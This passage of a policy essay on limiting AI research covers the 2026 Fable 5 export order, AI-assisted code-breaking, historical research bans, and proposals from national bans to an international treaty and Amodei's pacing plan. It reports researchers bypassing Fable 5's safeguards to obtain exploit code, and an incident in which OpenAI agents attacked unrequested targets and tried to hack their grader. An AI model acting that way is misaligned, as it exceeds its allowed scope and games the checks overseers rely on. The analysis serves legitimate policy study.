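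The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the other models were already in use, so anyone who doubted it could have repeated the test.

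If Anthropic was right, the order took almost nothing away from attackers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, a July 2026 essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that this made the restriction hard for the government to sustain. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique over 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to share information about new ways to get around its safeguards.

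The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but people who use Fable 5 see only its answers, not its code or trained parameters. The Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could argue that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions, but the rules don't normally treat the mere possibility of access as a release. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, partly on grounds of free access to information, much as opponents of the encryption controls had appealed to free speech.

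The order was short-lived, but it still influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad release on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. The administration finished a framework for these decisions in August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. The framework would be a poor foundation for a lasting curb, because nobody outside the government can tell whether it treats competitors alike.

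### Code-breaking by AI

The cryptography case began without any limit on research. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK belongs to a new generation of "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that no system in use was affected. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

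This was close to an ideal outcome, because a weak design failed before anybody relied on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that AI had become good at code-breaking at almost the best possible time. The world is only now choosing its new standards, so people can still drop the bad ones easily.

On 30 November Anthropic published further results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. The results included a new quantum attack on some lattice systems. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose work helped to found modern cryptography, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that threatening systems now in use would take quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions".

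By then Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They had told the government but didn't publish what they found. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. US authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat, but Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value.

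Press reports then revealed that the NSA had asked the companies to stop looking. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, relies on two anonymous sources, who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The companies hadn't broken the encryption, VandeHei writes, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

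In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would withhold their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also defended testing their models for such abilities, citing Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman was more accommodating the next day, telling a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

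Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but wouldn't slow research. She wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate so that people have time to repair systems in use when a discovery threatens them. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so less research would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, but many cryptographers without such a stake would make the same argument.

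The argument is very good for HAWK but less complete for cryptography already in use. Finding a flaw in an unused design helps only the defenders. Once billions of devices depend on a method, finding a flaw also helps attackers until people have replaced the method, and careful disclosure doesn't stop a spy from stealing the result. The best reason to pause the research itself is that there would then be no result to steal.

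The pause would still have to last long enough to be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after their statement, and most organisations will presumably take longer. The best Chinese models are about three months behind. America would lose its lead well before the repairs were finished if Chinese laboratories are pursuing the same research independently, but a pause could give organisations useful extra time if those laboratories depend on stealing American results. People outside the intelligence agencies can't tell which is true.

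Secrecy has also become harder. The warnings of December 2026 revealed to every rival that there was something to find, as the closed physics departments do in Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb. But the government could hardly have persuaded companies to replace their encryption without giving a reason.

### Which limits held

The seven cases differ in ways that might explain their results.

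| Limit | Number of actors | Ease of detecting a breach | Commercial value | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small, mostly public field | Fairly easy, since colleagues would notice | Low at first | Many safer experiments | Held for seven months |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Nearly all states | Very hard | Low | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
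| Encryption exports, 1990s | Thousands of companies and programmers | Easy to spot products, hard to stop copies | High | Hundreds of foreign products | Delayed strong encryption, then collapsed |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Scientists on about 20 projects | Easy for public grants, hard elsewhere | Low | Safer experiments; other funders | Held within its narrow limits |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | A few laboratories | Uncertain | Low | Mirror molecules made without cells | No known breach, but nobody can do it yet |
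| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | One company | Very easy | Very high | Several other models | Held for 18 days |
| AI cryptography, since autumn 2026 | At least three companies | Hard, because the work is internal | Modest by itself | Foreign laboratories | Reported pauses, too recent to judge |

Restrictions seem to work better when they apply to few actors, at least for a while. Anthropic complied with the June order immediately, despite the lost sales, because the government knew whom to punish and could easily see whether the models were available. The encryption controls had to restrain thousands of programmers, whose customers could buy abroad. Low commercial value probably made it easier for biologists to hold back, but it didn't deter the Soviet Union, which wanted military power and expected nobody to find out.

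The limits that held were also narrow or short, and none stopped an entire profitable field for years. Berg and his colleagues, for example, gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months and could expect to resume them.

How well people obey a restriction also doesn't show how much it helps. Anthropic fully obeyed the June order, but attackers could apparently have used other models to do the same things. Biologists obeyed the DNA pause, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than feared, so the pause may have prevented no harm. The Soviet Union violated the weapons treaty on a vast scale, but the world may still be safer with the treaty than without it.

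Supporters of a ban can cite Asilomar and opponents can cite Biopreparat, but even a count that favours neither side depends on which cases it includes. People clearly evaded two of the seven limits (29%), the weapons treaty and the encryption controls. Mirror life and AI cryptography arguably don't count yet, and without them the figure is two in five, or 40%. Adding the bans on human cloning, which nobody is known to have broken, lowers it to 33%. Adding the scientific consensus against gene-edited babies, which the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied in 2018, raises it to 43%. In the main example of a ban on advanced AI, the break-even chance of evasion was 37.5%, so a single extra case can move the figure from one side of break-even to the other.

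The count may also treat as successes some limits that were broken in secret, since the Soviet programme would have looked like compliance for most of its existence. It probably misses research that scientists quietly decided against, because decisions made without a letter or a conference leave hardly any record. And seven cases are too few to separate four explanations from one another or from luck.

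### Where AI research fits

The answer depends on which part of AI research people want to limit. Training the most advanced models has some of the features that made the June order enforceable, because only a few companies can do it and they need large data centres, which a government could find. But their products are worth far more than anything the biologists of 1974 gave up, and both states and companies want the models' abilities for themselves. A long ban on training would therefore apply to detectable facilities, as in the easier cases, but states and companies would be more tempted to break it than anyone was to break the limits that held.

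AI models that people can already download are more like the encryption program PGP. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models can work only at the right chokepoints, the few places where a government can still intervene. Once an encryption program was on the internet, governments had no such place to enforce their controls.

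Research that uses an existing model to make discoveries may be the hardest to police. Wheatley reports that security experts doubted the NSA's idea of requiring clearances for such work, because the companies employ researchers from many countries and foreign rivals could continue it. One of them, Christopher Soghoian, said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The work would also be hard to detect, since Anthropic put the cost of the HAWK result at about $100,000, far too little for anyone to notice by monitoring data centres. A laboratory that had promised to stop could do the same work on its own computers over a long weekend, and an inspector would have to read its records to find out.

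## Current proposals to curb AI research, and who would hold power under each

Inspectors who can read a laboratory's private records have considerable power over it, and so does whoever sends them. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ in who would hold that power: a judge, a government department, two superpowers, a few evaluators, or no one in particular. They also close different routes to catastrophe, and those that do most to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI tend to need the most authority.

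### Prohibition by law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The statement doesn't say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves, and whoever did would have wide discretion to keep or lift the ban.

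In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot". Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, makes the same demand in *Superintelligent AI*, on the grounds that leading experts put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with nuclear war. Waiting for a warning is a poor policy if the first serious failure may leave no chance to recover. But the experts' alarm about the danger doesn't show that a prohibition would hold.

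Legislators have started to write such prohibitions. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The ban would be permanent, and the Cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a similar ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a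 superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

Unlike the Statement, the American bill would make its ban permanent. In the moratorium game that Roussel and colleagues analysed, states keep to a pause more readily if it leads to safe superintelligence, so a permanent ban might be harder for other countries to accept. The new department would also give the president, who appoints the Cabinet, a large say over which AI systems count as too advanced, and a president could abuse that power.

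Either ban would bind only one country. *An International Agreement* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Raschka's December figures suggest an even shorter time, since the best Chinese open-weight model was then about three months behind the best public closed one. A national ban could still be a useful first step, but by itself it would only prevent a takeover by misaligned AI built in that country.

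Campaigners have also tried to stop the companies without a new law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

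If the plaintiffs won, a judge would decide how far five of the world's leading developers may go, but would have no authority over the Chinese laboratories that trail them. The case could also leave outsiders knowing less about the danger, because if a company's warnings become evidence against it, its lawyers will advise its leaders to stop giving them.

### A treaty led by two governments

*An International Agreement*, from November 2025, gives much more detail about how a prohibition might work across borders. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and their governments would be the first members of an Executive Council in charge of the agreement. The halt could last for decades.

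The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in January 2025. That training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement explicitly exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

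To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate the world's AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored building. If each H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone who hid a few chips could therefore break the approval rules quite easily, but would need much more time or many more chips to break the ban on large models.

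The restrictions on research are the most contentious part, and the institute's researchers write that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They give three reasons for making an exception:

1. Algorithms improve steadily. By the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and in the end ordinary home computers.
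2. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The invention of the transformer cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could defeat the limits with little warning.
3. A different kind of AI might work with far less computing than today's neural networks need. Goertzel hopes for exactly this from Hyperon.

These reasons are persuasive if the aim is a halt lasting decades. They imply that governments must either restrict the work of perhaps tens of thousands of specialists or let it continue and eventually monitor everybody's computer. The proposal is to restrict the specialists and check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also examine the permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

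The draft addresses mistrust through reciprocal verification, in which the United States and China would each gather evidence about the other instead of relying on a neutral agency. This is a sensible response to the history of the Biological Weapons Convention, and large data centres are easier to recognise than germ weapons factories. But the researchers concede that verification would risk leaking sensitive information, and a similar objection helped defeat inspections for biological weapons.

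If inspectors found a violation, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. It could then use unspecified "other means" to disrupt the project, presumably including sabotage or force. The chips would stay in place, so a government that abandoned the agreement could start building superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give other governments perhaps a decade's warning, but people would lose the use of today's AI.

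If it held, the agreement would greatly reduce the risk of misaligned takeover and stop a company from using its own superintelligence to seize power. It would do less to prevent misuse, since criminals could keep the open-weight models they already have. It would also leave two governments with authority over everyone else's AI. Other states could join the Council later if the founders approved. Until then, their position would be much like Poland's when its neighbours preserved their balance of power at its expense.

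No government has adopted the plan, and the institute's researchers accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. They suggest starting with steps that build confidence. According to Amodei, the White House has taken one small step of this kind by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for slower, better coordinated development. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions to follow.

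### Can governments still control AI through chips?

The plan depends on controlling computing power. Figures published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, make this look harder. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates had usually been too high.

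A leading model of 2026 requires, on a generous estimate, 10²⁶ operations of computing. That is a hundred times the draft agreement's upper limit, so the limit would cover such a model today. If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, the computing required for an equally capable model falls to the limit in ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years. *An International Agreement* uses a yearly gain of 3 times, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 6 times.

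| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until an equally capable model needs only 10²⁴ operations | Years until it needs only 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |

At the fastest rate of progress, it would take a little over five years before someone with $500,000 worth of 2025 chips could train the equal of a leading 2026 model in a week without asking permission. At the slowest rate, which might result if the research restrictions worked fairly well, it would take more than two decades. A fixed limit on computing would therefore stay useful for only a few years if research continues. To keep it useful for longer, governments would have to lower it repeatedly or restrict research as well, as the draft proposes. Both are poorly suited to slow institutions, which Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares to Tolkien's Treebeard,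 who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

The table assumes that the trend continues at the same rate under a ban, which is doubtful. Researchers need a lot of computing to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Restricting chips would therefore slow the algorithmic progress that makes chip limits obsolete. Governments could also catch developers more easily by watching the chips they use for experiments than by counting operations in a final training run. Monitoring chips still looks useful for slowing the field, but much less reliable for telling whether a particular model is dangerous.

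A second difficulty is that governments may already have missed the draft agreement's deadline. The draft says they must act before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because they would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Companies now report that AI contributes substantially to building its successors, and strong open-weight models are on computers all over the world. Controls on running them would be far more intrusive than the inspections in the draft.

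### Slowing the leaders down

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards a halt as infeasible and undesirable. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes slowing the growth of models' abilities and gives two reasons for doing so now. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work.

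Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The incident also bears on whether many AIs would restrain one another, because these agents cooperated against the wishes of the people who ran them, something the pricing experiments didn't show. But the agents apparently all belonged to one company, so the incident is better evidence about copies and closely related agents than about agents from rival developers.

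Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult.
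3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout. Amodei thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Gan's model, in which nearly all the benefit of slowing down comes from what people learn about safety in the meantime.

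Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within a day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Many of their employees had already signed a statement with a similar title. By 28 July, it had 1,134 signatories from leading AI companies, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories ask governments to help develop ways to keep AI under meaningful human oversight. The statement doesn't call for a halt to research, as Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Tagged with evaluating AI* points out.

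*Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports President Trump's view that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake America. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He suspected that they were partly worried about lawsuits.

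Sacks has a point that AI companies could slow down on their own, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model this year. But Gan's model shows why a company might not want to slow down alone. An agreement between competitors would change this, though they may well need the government's permission to make one, because such agreements tend to raise concerns under competition law.

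On 29 September Trump brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei said it was only a start, and Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing, so any ban on superintelligence will now have to define the term carefully.

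Amodei cites banking as a precedent for voluntary inspection, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works inside an AI company by invitation can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

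Amodei seems to accept at least part of this. In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that a company that obeyed it should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Those two provisions would spread power, because dozens of state governments and anyone harmed could challenge a company even if the industry had captured the federal government.

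The rest of the plan mostly preserves the existing order. The leading companies would slow down together, America would keep its lead, and export controls would continue to hold China back. According to Goertzel, officials in Beijing denounced the September essay as a "Cold War playbook" disguised as safety. He agrees that developers are proceeding without adequate care, but thinks that sincere worry is mixed with self-interest and "a particular flavor of elitism". In his view, people and companies become grandiose and self-protective when they compete for limited resources, however good their intentions. If he is right, asking the winners of that competition to set the pace would be unwise even if they were sincere.

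Goertzel criticizes motives, but a self-interested proposal can still reduce the risk. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that it can draw its rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety, but admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz raises the more practical objections that a company can set a good example from second place and that even the "top" is woefully inadequate. If he is right, a slower race with better safety practices could still end in a misaligned takeover.

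### Early access for the government

The American government already had a milder arrangement. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order aims to protect computer systems and American inventions while reducing the burden of regulation. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing on 21 May because he feared the text would get in the way of America's lead over China.

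Thirty days of early access helps against misuse, because officials can find out whether a model will help someone attack power stations and can warn the owners. It does little about a misaligned AI that a company uses only internally, because the access period is tied to a release. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president called the order a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

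The framework also gives one government early access to every leading American model. That government could use the thirty days to repair its own systems or to look for ways to break into other people's. The order disclaims any power to license AI, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 ten days later made requests for access hard to refuse. A published law requiring the same access would at least let courts and voters see how officials used that access.

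### Spreading AI and speeding up defence

Buterin objects to handing such decisions to any single authority. His alternative is "d/acc", where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should hurry to build technologies that favour defenders, because when defence is easier, nobody has to decide who the good people are. His examples include better ventilation against airborne disease, vaccines, software with mathematical proofs of security, and tools that help people judge what they read online.

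This proposal is Bostrom's differential development with the added requirement that a defence should not depend on a powerful centre. A school air filter that removes viruses protects the children whoever is in government. A worldwide surveillance system might also stop an epidemic, but it would put everybody at the mercy of whoever ran it.

Buterin accepts that defence may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he favours clearer legal liability and, if that proves too weak, the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that lets them keep running only if three international bodies all sign an approval each week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies could not switch off one country's AI and leave another's running.

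The design answers a valid objection to a pause, that someone could use it to get ahead, because nobody could use this brake that way. But it gives each of the three bodies a veto over most of the world's AI, and a body that could stop every AI-run hospital or bank might be tempted to ask for something in return for not doing so. The design would also take years to work, because the machines already in use don't have the chip.

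Naam's plural AI would widen access further. It would give no office any new authority, so it is the best of the proposals at preventing a monopoly created by law. But it contains nothing to stop a monopoly from arising by other means. If an AI company were about to get a decisive lead, someone would have to make it share, and Naam's plan gives no one the power to do that.

*An International Agreement* argues that defence is not enough. Some attacks may be cheap to carry out and impractical to stop, possibly including attacks with biological weapons. Even where defenders win in the long run, attackers may have a period when the new AI exists but the repairs haven't been made. The PHP flaws illustrate this delay well, since attackers broke into firewalls within days of the fix. It is less certain that some attacks will be both cheap and impractical to stop. The researchers call it "overwhelmingly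 likely" that at least one technology will make such attacks possible, but this is a forecast about inventions nobody has made, much like Bostrom's black ball.

### Resilience without curbs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this discussion starts from the wrong premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Hospitals, banks and courts adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so society has time to adjust.

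Narayanan and Kapoor argue that to keep advanced AI out of the wrong hands, governments would have to limit control of it to very few actors, which would create single points of failure. If everybody depends on three closed models, one flaw or bad decision affects everybody. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They would strengthen defences where attacks arrive, for example by improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails, because a model asked to write a polite email has no way to detect how the sender will use it. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on the risks.

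Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if their picture of AI were wrong. Their worry about single points of failure also agrees with the earlier calculation about shared flaws. However, they treat catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and their reasons for calm depend on slow adoption. Adoption is slow at a power company with equipment from the 1980s, but an AI laboratory can put a new model to work on AI research the day it finishes training. Amodei's fear is about what happens inside such laboratories, and regulators of hospitals or banks could not slow that down.

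### Stopping the least careful builder without creating a ruler

The proposals line up fairly neatly along one trade-off, though none of them sits quite at either end.

| Proposal | What it does most about | Main gap | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bans | Misaligned takeover at home | Builders abroad | A government department or a court |
| *An International Agreement* | Misaligned takeover; seizure of power by a company | Abuse by the two leading states | The American and Chinese governments |
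| Amodei's slowdown | Misaligned takeover | Seizure of power by a leading company or state | Leading companies and their evaluators |
| US early access | Misuse by outsiders | AI that companies use only internally | The White House |
| Buterin's d/acc | Misuse; seizure of power | Misaligned takeover before defences are ready | Defenders everywhere, and three bodies if the brake exists |
| Naam's plural AI | Seizure of power | Misaligned takeover; attacks nobody can stop | Users and smaller developers |
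| Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience | Misuse and accidents | A sudden leap inside a laboratory | Existing regulators and institutions |

An authority that can stop every dangerous AI project on Earth could probably stop many other things too, and might become a singleton. Without such an authority, people's safety depends on the least careful builder with enough computing power. Adding careful builders doesn't help unless they can restrain the least careful one.

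How bad the dilemma is depends on what the authority has to watch. As long as advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors need only monitor data centres and chip factories, and don't have to control what people read, say or buy. Once a dangerous model fits on a few ordinary computers, enforcement starts to resemble Bostrom's surveillance collar. The figures in the efficiency table suggest that this could happen within a decade. This is a reason to act soon if governments are going to act at all, but it also makes a ban lasting generations look much more threatening to liberty than one lasting five years.

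Supporters of a treaty answer that going without one would concentrate power even more. *An International Agreement* predicts that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with hardly any public oversight. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a single winner, but a weaker one to Naam or Buterin, who hope that no winner will emerge. It also assumes that the treaty would work as intended and that the race would go badly.

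Reciprocal verification lets two rivals inspect each other instead of trusting a world government, and each has a strong reason to expose the other's cheating. But they have no such reason to protect third parties. The US and China might both be content to see every other country, and their own citizens, go without advanced AI. Drexler's conditions for collusion make this worrying, because there are only two actors, they meet repeatedly, and they want the same thing on this question. A Council with more members, including states that have no AI industry to protect, would be slower but harder to corrupt.

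The terms for ending a ban deserve as much attention as the terms for imposing it. The draft suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have had several years of success and the world has set up a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. That project might well produce a single superintelligence under a single authority. People who accept the treaty because they fear that outcome could find that they had only postponed it, unless the treaty also settled who would own the resulting AI and who could dismiss the project's managers.

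### What opinion polls can settle

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 8 October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

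The Statement on Superintelligence makes public approval its second condition for lifting a ban. Given these poll results, a government would currently struggle to claim that approval. The polls are also evidence that slowing AI is not a fringe demand, and they suggest that a politician who proposed it would not necessarily lose votes.

Answers to these two poll questions are much weaker evidence of which curb people want. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could support Amodei's slowdown, the Sanders bill or just stricter testing. Neither question mentions a drawback, such as later cures for diseases, higher costs or inspectors in data centres, and people often change their answers when a pollster mentions one. Someone can also be somewhat concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely.

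Whether a ban would work depends on chips, algorithms and the behaviour of other governments. Opinion polls can't settle that question, because most respondents know little about these subjects and the experts disagree. An international ban would also need support in countries that the American polls don't cover. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.
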